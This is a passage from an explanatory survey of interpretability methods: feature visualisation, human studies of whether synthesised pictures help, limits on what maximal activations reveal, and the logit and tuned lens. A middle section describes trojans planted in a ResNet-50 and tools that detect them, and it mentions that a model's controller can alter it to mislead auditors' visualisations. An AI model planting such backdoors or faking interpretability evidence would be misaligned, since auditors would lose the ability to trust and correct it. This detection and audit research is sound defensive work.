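3. Give each phrase to an image generator and run the new images through the network. Count how many produce an activation above the unit's top 1% on ordinary photographs.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method produced the candidate phrases "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Of the images generated for the first phrase, 98% passed the threshold, compared with 26% for the second. Both phrases had seemed to fit the photographs, so the difference showed only in the new images.

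On a ResNet-50, the labels passed this test 86.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP to choose labels, and 45.0% for Network Dissection. However, Ji and colleagues discard labels that score below the initial average, then recalculate the average. If four labels score 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, for example, removing the two lowest raises the average from 55% to 85%, even though no label has improved. Without the verification step, the method scored 72.9%, which is a fairer measure of how good its proposed labels are.

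A high score shows that images made from the phrase activate the unit, but the unit may be responding to something else in them. A generator asked for a curly coat will probably draw a whole dog, and the unit may respond to the face. Pictures of sheep or curly wigs would help show whether it responds to the coat or the face. The test can also confirm one meaning of a polysemantic unit and miss the others, although grouping the crops reduces this risk.

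The test also depends on the generator producing the right kind of image. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the generated images had the wrong viewpoint and texture, and the average score was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a network trained on ordinary scenes.

Even a correct label describes only what a unit responds to most strongly. Ji and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50 used a unit that responded to cats' eyes by removing it. Accuracy fell mainly for cats and related animals, which is direct evidence that the network's classifications depended on the unit.

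A set of well-labelled features can fall far short of a full explanation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified a circuit in CLIP, a group of connected features that seemed to carry out a particular computation. When the study kept only these features and disrupted all the others, the output was about as poor as when it kept a random group of the same size. When it instead put a random group in place of the circuit and restored the other features, starting with the most active, the output stayed poor however many it restored. CLIP therefore needed the circuit's features, but they could not produce the output without the rest of the network.

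## Do the pictures help people predict or debug a network?

A unit's label can be correct even if the synthesised picture that suggested it added nothing to what ordinary photographs would have shown. To find out what the pictures add, researchers give people a task with a known answer and compare those who have the pictures with those who don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure for this, which it calls explanation utility:

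$$U=P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation})-P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If people predict a unit's behaviour correctly 60% of the time without pictures and 67% with them, the pictures' predictive utility is 7 percentage points. Debugging utility is the difference pictures make to the chance that a person repairs an error.

### Which photograph excites the unit more?

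*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of channels inside GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it very little. These images were either all synthesised, using the method from *Feature Visualization*, or all natural photographs. The participant also saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the high one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

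The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthesised images, 92% with natural photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. The synthesised images clearly helped, but less than the photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

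A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. Participants with experience of convolutional networks did no better than the others. In the first experiment, channels the researchers chose for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

Photographs may have an advantage here because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but their task cannot test the main argument for synthesis. When the reference photographs and the correct answer all show a dog with a tennis ball, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the dog or the ball excites the channel.

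### Which part of the photograph matters?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that does require this knowledge. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more.

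Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60% with no reference images and 67% with nine synthesised ones. It was 66 to 67% with natural photographs, with a mixture of natural and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The synthesised images therefore improved accuracy, but not measurably more than photographs did.

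Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was easier to see gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied part of the image. Some trials were also hard regardless of the pictures, because the two copies had similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

The poor result was partly due to the older synthesis method, since people did better on this kind of task with MACO's pictures. But none of Fel and colleagues' four conditions used natural photographs, so their experiment does not show whether MACO's pictures are more useful than photographs.

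### Are newer networks easier to understand?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with two different photographs on nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

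With natural reference photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for all nine networks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to synthesis on newer networks because researchers developed the method mostly on GoogLeNet, although the team adjusted the most important settings for each network.

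They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most and least activating ImageNet photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation and the corresponding low end. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthesised ones, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do. The synthesised images had helped people recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but were little help with even slightly weaker ones.

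Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that the task is flawed because participants can choose correctly by ruling out the wrong photograph. If one of the new photographs resembles the reference images that don't excite the unit, the other is probably the answer, and a participant can pick it without knowing what excites the unit.

To measure this effect, they replaced the reference photographs that strongly activated each unit with ones from the middle of its activation range. These should have been almost useless, but people were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% and 80% on these two networks. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer. This reverses their order, so small differences between networks on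 this task mean little.

The evidence that natural photographs help more than synthesised images is stronger. In one condition of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed people a single exciting image and no unexciting ones, so people could not rule out an answer in this way. They were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised image.

### Replacing the participants with a program

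Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) simulates the experiment more cheaply, using a measure of image similarity. A program compares each new photograph with the reference images and chooses an answer. A unit's score is the share of trials the program gets right.

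Zimmermann and others later developed their own automated score, also based on similarity between pairs of images. According to Colin and colleagues, the score correlates with the human results, and networks' scores differ mainly because of a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

*Mechanistic Interpretability*, a page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes plans to use such a score during training to encourage units that people can understand. The risk is that training could raise the score by making the photographs that activate each unit most strongly look more alike, without making the unit's weaker responses any easier to predict.

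### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests repeating the occlusion experiment with meaningful directions in a layer instead. Colin and colleagues used directions in their study, with features from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers.

For each feature, participants saw a picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Neither task listed possible answers, so participants could not work by elimination. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

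The location score in the table runs from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were. The first two networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from images, with or without text.

| Network | Location | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
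| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People could predict where features would be active in all six networks, a better result than on the harder version of the earlier task. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although its features scored lowest on both location and agreement, so confidence is poor evidence that someone has understood a feature.

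The location score depends on heatmaps, which can be wrong, but when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a second heatmap method, the networks ranked in broadly the same order. A more important limitation here is that everyone saw all three kinds of explanation, so the study does not show how much the synthesised picture contributed.

*VITAL* (2025), which introduces another way of synthesising pictures, also asked people for free descriptions. Its 58 participants first judged how well pictures matched a given word, which told them what the pictures were supposed to show. They then described pictures without any hint, which is closer to what a researcher has to do. The paper reports that people understood VITAL's pictures better than those of earlier methods. This helps researchers choose between methods, but people may describe a picture clearly and still be unable to predict what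 the network will do.

### Finding a planted flaw

Debugging is a more practical test, but nobody has a complete list of a network's real faults to check the results against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. A trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. For example, they relabelled some training photographs containing forks as "cicada", and the network learned to associate forks with cicadas.

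Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as an elephant-skin texture that produced the label "ice cream". The last four were ordinary objects, including the fork. The patches worked in 92 to 98% of test images, the styles in 82 to 100% and the objects in only 31 to 43%.

The researchers first tested 16 methods, including saliency methods, that highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer. They ran each method on images containing a trigger patch and measured how well the highlighting matched the patch's position. Most did barely better than a simple edge detector, if at all, even though the trigger was already in the image.

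Nine synthesis tools had a harder task because they had to produce something resembling the trigger without an example of it. Each tool generated 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective. They asked people to identify the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool's images were shown to a separate group of 100 people, and another 100 people saw the images from all nine.

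| Tool | How it produces images | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a small trigger that produces the wrong class | Among the worst |
| Frequency-space visualisation (two versions) | Maximises the class logit, or inner units that raise it | Among the worst |
| Visualisation drawn by a small network, inner units | Maximises inner units that raise the logit | In between |
| Visualisation drawn by a small network, class logit | Maximises the logit directly | Among the best |
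| Adversarial patch | Optimises the pixels of a patch pasted into photographs | In between |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | Use an image generator to draw the patch | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds natural images that the network represents much like such patches | Among the best |

People using the best tool identified the right trigger 49% of the time, almost four times the rate from guessing. No tool worked for the style triggers. The group that saw images from all nine tools did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions in place of people, and it did worse.

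Maximising a logit can miss a trojan because the network has also learned what the class normally looks like, so an image that maximises "bullfrog" may just show a frog. The patch methods avoid some of this by searching for a patch that, when pasted into a photograph of something else, makes the network classify it as "bullfrog". This cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the logit methods was also among the best. It used the same objective as one of the worst methods but produced the image differently.

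In some ways, the task was easier than real debugging. The tools were aimed at the class that each trojan produced, and the right answer was among the eight options participants were given. Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. The task was harder than real debugging in that participants could not test their guesses on the network. The benchmark does not measure how useful the tools are for debugging, because participants only had to identify the trigger and debugging requires fixing the error.

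### The follow-up competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, invited other researchers to beat the 49% record. Yun's team did so with an improved version of the patch generator. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers in the same network, all of which were ordinary objects.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
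|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Correct | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | "Christmas tree" |
| FEUD | Correct | "Basket" | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Prototype Generation maximises the class logit with only weak constraints on the image. FEUD synthesises a trigger, describes it in words and then redraws it with a diffusion model. RFLA-Gen2 is the improved patch generator. TextCAVs converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then calculates, without making a picture, how strongly the score for a class responds to movement in that direction.

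These results are much better than the crowdworkers', and they show that experts can use synthesis tools to find real dependencies in a network. But the two methods that found all four triggers both compare the flawed network with an ordinary one, which helps to separate the planted association from everything else the network has learned about the class. Someone looking for an unknown fault will often have no clean copy to compare with. The style triggers also remained unsolved.

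### Testing synthesised images on brains

Feeding a synthesised image back into the network that produced it mainly shows that the search worked. Neuroscientists can make a more independent check. They record how an animal's neurons respond to ordinary images, train a network to predict those responses, and synthesise an image that should excite a chosen neuron. They then show the image to the animal and record the neuron's response.

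In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this with macaques, and Walker and colleagues with mice. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, cite both studies as examples of synthesis finding patterns that exceed anything in natural images. Such experiments test whether the image excites the real neuron, but not whether a person looking at it can tell why.

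*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applied the same idea to people. The study used activations from Inception v3 to predict brain activity measured with fMRI, synthesised images for whole regions of the visual cortex, and showed those images to participants in a scanner. It reports that the method worked.

Bladon and Bent, by contrast, did not test their images on brains. They examined TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex, to see whether it had learned what different regions are known to prefer. For each of seven regions, they searched for a still image that maximised

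$$\bar y_{\text{region}}-\bar y_{\text{rest}}-\lambda\lVert S\rVert^2$$

where the first two terms are the average predicted activity in the region and in the rest of the cortex, and $S$ is the set of wave strengths that make up the image. Subtracting activity elsewhere discourages images that excite the whole cortex. They used no image generator that could have supplied a face by itself.

The images for the early visual areas, from V1 to V4, progressed from small edges to larger curves. The still images for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The images for the fusiform face area contained eyes, noses and mouths. These results match what neuroscientists already knew. The images for a region that prefers scenes showed parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as buildings or landscapes.

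The best image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face, but the comparison used only one photograph. The image with the highest predicted activation was also not clearly the most facelike of those produced from different starting points, so a researcher who kept only that image could miss the one that was easiest to recognise.

These results support the claim that TRIBE v2 has learned some of the brain's known preferences. They are weaker evidence that the method could reveal unknown ones, because Bladon and Bent knew what each region was supposed to respond to when they looked at the images. They also replaced one of the face images in their main comparison with the clearest face their method had produced. A stronger test would be to have people describe the images without knowing the target regions.

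### Do experts get more out of the pictures?

Researchers who rely on synthesised pictures could object that they use a picture to form a hypothesis and then test it in other ways, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve detectors. Most of these experiments instead test how well people choose a photograph after looking at a few pictures for several seconds.

The experiments give little evidence that expertise alone makes the difference. Borowski and colleagues found no advantage for experts, and two of the researchers who designed the occlusion task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. In the same task, people who saw five photographs and four synthesised images did no better than those who saw only one kind of image.

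But none of the prediction experiments let people test a hypothesis by editing an image or examining the weights. A picture can also help people decide what to test, as the synthesised bird feeder did for Neuhaus and colleagues. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions does not measure this benefit.

The competition came closer to real research, and four of the five entries identified at least three of the four secret triggers. But TextCAVs found all four triggers without pictures, so the experts' success does not show that the pictures were necessary. A better experiment would give two groups of researchers the same flawed network and the same tools, except that only one group could synthesise images, and compare how many flaws each group found and fixed.

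## When can the input that excites a unit most explain the unit?

People may do poorly with synthesised pictures because they misread them, or because the pictures contain too little information about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues investigated the second possibility without human participants in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They tested whether a network processes synthesised pictures as it processes photographs, and they proved that the location of a function's maximum implies little about the rest of the function.

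### Following a picture through the layers

If a synthesised picture for "cat" explains how a network recognises photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs, such as units for paws and fur. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1, with pictures made by the method from *Feature Visualization*. They used output units because each one is meant to detect a known class.

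They picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten pictures for each and recorded the activations in every layer. They did the same for ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. To compare two images, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. Without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of activations and $d_i$ is the difference between the rank of activation $i$ in one image and its rank in the other. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two photographs of cats give activations of (5, 3, 1, 0) and (9, 4, 2, 1). The order is the same, so $\rho$ is 1. If a synthesised cat gives (1, 9, 4, 2), its ranks differ from those of the photographs by 3, 1, 1 and 1, and $\rho$ is −0.2.

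Even unrelated images have some activity in common, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the result for each layer:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{picture and photographs}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}}-\rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The score is 1 if the synthesised picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the average correlation is 0.40 between photographs of two cats, 0.30 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between the synthesised cat and photographs of cats, the score is 0.2.

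The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

The scores stayed low even in layers whose units respond to parts of objects. Low scores in only the earliest layers would not matter much, because a picture can have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. The rise in later layers is weak evidence in the pictures' favour, because the search maximised the logit, which the last layers feed into almost directly.

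Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether the pictures failed only because they were unlike the training photographs. They recalculated the baselines with NINCO, a collection of photographs that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a synthesised picture and a photograph of its class. Unfamiliar content alone therefore does not explain the low scores. Synthesised pictures may differ from photographs in more extreme ways, but although that would help explain why they failed, it would not defend their use.

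The experiment covered ten classes, one network and one method of synthesis. It tested only output units, so it does not show that a picture of a curve detector, for example, would fail.

The score also depends on what else the photographs contain. Most photographs of cows include grass, so a picture of a cow without grass would score lower even if grass doesn't affect the unit. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error. If a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check even though the cow is irrelevant. They call the check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a picture. The example of the cow without grass suggests that it isn't strictly necessary either, though a score near 0 in most layers is hard to explain by missing background alone.

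### Methods that keep pictures closer to photographs

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduced a method that passes a version of this check. It starts with a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit. Leaving out the random crops and noise, it maximises

$$h(x)-\lambda\,\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi(x_0)\rVert$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation and $\Phi$ gives the activations in one of the earlier layers. The penalty discourages changes that would make the network process the image differently.

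For class logits, the activations from these pictures correlated more strongly with the activations from photographs of the class than the photographs' activations correlated with each other. Conventional visualisations scored badly. Without the penalty, the pictures became more like conventional visualisations, and with a very strong penalty, their scores fell in the later layers.

Much of this similarity arises because the method starts with a photograph and penalises departures from its activations. Accentuated pictures can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated the logits that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most, the method added features of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the photograph. They therefore recommend showing only the changes in regions that a heatmap marks as important, which makes the explanation depend on the heatmap too.

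*VITAL* matches activations to those of real photographs instead of maximising them. To make a picture of a class, it takes 50 photographs of that class, sorts each one's activations within each channel from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted values across the photographs. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted activations match those averages. Filling the image with copies of one strongly activating pattern therefore no longer helps, unless real photographs also contain many copies.

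The researchers then classified the pictures with the networks used to produce them. A ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, but only 29.4% of MACO's and 21.3% of those made with the frequency-space method. It classified MACO's picture for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second. Another logit can rise more than the intended one, so an image can strongly excite a class's output unit even though the network assigns it to a different class.

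VITAL's pictures would probably do well on the similarity check, because the method matches activations directly. But they also show whatever usually appears with the object in the reference photographs. For units inside the network, VITAL reduces this problem by giving more weight to activations that a separate method identifies as relevant to the unit.

### How much a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues proved a more basic limitation, which better pictures do not remove. Suppose a search finds the images that give a unit its lowest and highest activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. A user who knows these two images and their activations has to predict the activation $f(x)$ for any other image $x$. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule for making such predictions a decoder.

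One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint, $m$. The true activation lies between the two extremes, so the error can never exceed half the range:

$$m=\tfrac{1}{2}(f_{\min}+f_{\max}),\qquad |f(x)-m|\le f_{\max}-m$$

They proved that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Take any decoder $D$ and any network unit $f$. There is always another possible unit $f'$ with the same two extremes for which

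$$\max_x\,|f'(x)-D(x)|\ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

In other words, on at least one image, the decoder's prediction for $f'$ is wrong by half the range or more.

The inputs that excite a unit least and most don't determine how it responds to the inputs in between. For example, if an image is a single pixel with brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, one unit might compute $x^{10}$ and another $x^{0.1}$. Both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, but at $x=0.5$ the first is about 0.001 and the second is about 0.93. Someone who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction for both units at $x=0.5$, and will be wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them.

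Two networks with one ReLU neuron each reach the full bound:

$$f_1(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad f_2(x)=1-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$$

Both functions are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, but at $x=0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1. Any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the networks. Each function is flat over half the interval, so one of its extremes is not unique, but giving the flat half a slight slope would make it unique and barely change the gap.

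In this example, the user cannot even tell whether the activation at 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no decoder can guarantee a correct answer to that question unless the function is constant.

Two units can have the same ten most exciting images and respond differently to every other image, so showing the top five or ten does not solve the problem. This is true even of photographs, which pass the similarity check automatically.

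Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a model can alter it to produce misleading visualisations with barely any change in its accuracy, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations alone.

### Knowledge that narrows the possibilities

A user who knows what kind of function a unit computes can sometimes do better. The table gives the main cases Geirhos and colleagues analysed. "Yes" means the extremes guarantee a correct answer for every input.

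| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value? | Can they tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
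| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on the slope helps because it keeps the function from changing much over a short distance. Suppose the function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, and its slope never exceeds 1.2. At $x=0.5$ it must be between 0.4 and 0.6, because it can rise by at most 0.6 over each half of the interval. With a limit of 2, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image networks have very steep slopes in some directions, so a limit that holds everywhere is unlikely to be small enough to help.

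It may seem surprising that a weighted sum of several inputs is not an exception. Here are two such functions of the pixels $p_1$ and $p_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

$$g_1=0.9p_1-0.1p_2+0.1,\qquad g_2=0.1p_1-0.9p_2+0.9$$

$g_1$ and $g_2$ are both 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both 0 when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, $g_1$ is 0.9 and $g_2$ is 0.1. The image that excites a unit most shows whether each weight is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

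If the search instead limits the length of the whole image as a vector, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is the filter itself, rescaled, which also shows the relative sizes of the weights. A single picture can therefore fully describe the pattern that a first-layer unit responds to, provided the user knows that the unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. The user doesn't have this knowledge about units in later layers.

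Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that units closer to this simple case are easier to understand. For each of 84 InceptionV1 units, they started with photographs that excited the unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as they optimised the images further. People had tended to predict a unit better if its gradient turned less in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the image strayed from a straight path, showed no relationship with how well people predicted the unit (0.02). They describe the evidence as preliminary.

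### Do trained units behave like the counterexamples?

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a misleading alternative to any unit exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how likely training is to do so, though they note that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

In the human prediction studies, people with synthesised pictures did better than chance, which suggests that trained units are more predictable than arbitrary functions. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer who predicts one function well must do badly on another with the same extremes. That is true across all possible functions, but it matters little in practice if training rarely produces the functions on which the observer does badly. The human studies are also limited because most tested only photographs with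 very high or very low activations.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) examined the whole range of activations. They switched off each channel of a trained ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every photograph in ImageNet's validation set. They then added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most strongly and working down.

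| Photographs included, strongest first | Share of effect: first layer | Share of effect: last group of layers | Share of effect: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs each have about 7.6 times the average effect, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. The figures may overstate the importance of weak activations, because Oikarinen and Weng added up changes without regard to direction, so thousands of small, accidental improvements and losses accumulate instead of cancelling out. Even so, a description based only on the strongest activations leaves out most of the channel's effect on the network's answers.

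A unit's weak activations matter less when they come from fainter versions of what excites it most, but some units respond weakly to different things. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to doglike animals at lower ones. Its most exciting image would probably show a snowy scene and no dogs. Another channel responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels. These two units were selected as examples, so they show that the problem occurs in ordinary training, but not how often.

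### Measuring the rest of the range

Researchers can also measure how a unit responds to inputs other than the one that excites it most, as Cammarata and colleagues did with the curve detectors. In the single-pixel example, measuring the activation at 0.5 would be enough to distinguish $x^{10}$ from $x^{0.1}$.

Researchers often choose the additional images by collecting photographs with activations above a cut-off. Zhou and colleagues point out that because high activations are rare, most of these photographs will lie just above the cut-off, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. In a simulation, they compared this approach with sampling images in proportion to $p(x)e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is an image's natural probability and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation. EnergyDPS approximates this distribution. When both methods were set to an average activation of 7, slightly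 raising that average changed the selection about twice as much with a cut-off as with weighted sampling.

Weighted sampling also gives information that the maximum alone does not. Suppose all brightness values in the single-pixel example are equally common, and let $\beta=2$. For $x^{10}$, values near 0.5 would appear about 0.14 times as often as values near 1. For $x^{0.1}$, they would appear about 0.87 times as often. A large enough sample would therefore distinguish the two functions, even though they have the same maximum. With real images, a viewer sees only a few samples and has to judge what they have in common.

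Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in a form that gives a prediction for every image:

$$f(x)\approx\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

$P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ appears in the image, as estimated by a model that matches images with text, and $w_i$ is a weight fitted to the unit's activations. The largest weights for the snow channel were 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". If a photograph has a probability of 0.9 for a snowmobile, 0.1 for a ski and 0 for a sled, these terms contribute about 2.8. Oikarinen and Weng fitted the weights on 70% of the images and kept 20% for testing, where they used a different model to estimate the concept probabilities. In another test, they replaced units' real activations with the predicted ones, and their explanations scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

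On a conference poster about their study, Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthesised pictures for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses.

A researcher can confirm a hypothesis about a unit without knowing what kind of function the unit computes. Suppose a picture suggests that a channel in the skin classifier responds to rulers. The researcher could write a rule that predicts the channel's activation and test it on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs that were not used to form the rule. If 950 predictions are accurate enough, the rule probably works for about 94 to 96% of photographs from that source. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst error on any possible image, because the test only estimates how often the rule fails on photographs like those in the sample.

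The rule also has to beat a simple baseline. If only 5% of the photographs contain rulers, always predicting a low activation could be right 95% of the time, so the researcher should report results separately for photographs with and without rulers. The rule would need a new test on photographs from another clinic, because the rulers there may look different, and Winkler and colleagues found that the type of scale bar mattered.

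## Do these methods work on language models?

Most of the ideas behind the earlier methods apply to language models, because a language model also turns its input into layers of activations and then into logits. However, its input and output are text, so a synthesised image cannot show what it has learned.

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A transformer, the usual design, then passes these lists through dozens of layers. At every position, each layer computes an update from the current list and those at earlier positions, and adds it:

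$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the update. After the last layer, the model normalises the list, which puts its numbers on a standard scale. It then multiplies the normalised list by a matrix $W_U$ to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the model adds a token to the input and repeats the calculation.

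### Reading a prediction before it is finished

Because each layer only adds to the list, the lists at every layer have the same length, and the last step of the model can run on any of them. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does exactly this:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

This amounts to setting all the later updates to zero. It needs no training, and it gives the words the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, these predictions approach the final output fairly steadily from layer to layer.

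*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the method unreliable on several other models. In two of them, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the last token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the method systematically favoured some tokens over others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between its average predictions and the model's final ones was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final predictions of two models from one family, one about 75 times larger than the other, was 0.0068 bits.

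The logit lens can give the wrong prediction even in a model with two words and two numbers. Suppose the numbers serve directly as the logits for "cat" and "dog", and the later layers always add (0, 3). For an intermediate list of (2, 0), the logit lens predicts "cat", but the final list is (2, 3), so the model predicts "dog". Adding the constant (0, 3) to the intermediate list would fix this. If the earlier layer instead stored evidence for "dog" in the first number and a later layer moved it to the second, the correction would require multiplying the list by a matrix, because adding a constant would not move the evidence.

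The tuned lens learns both corrections for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

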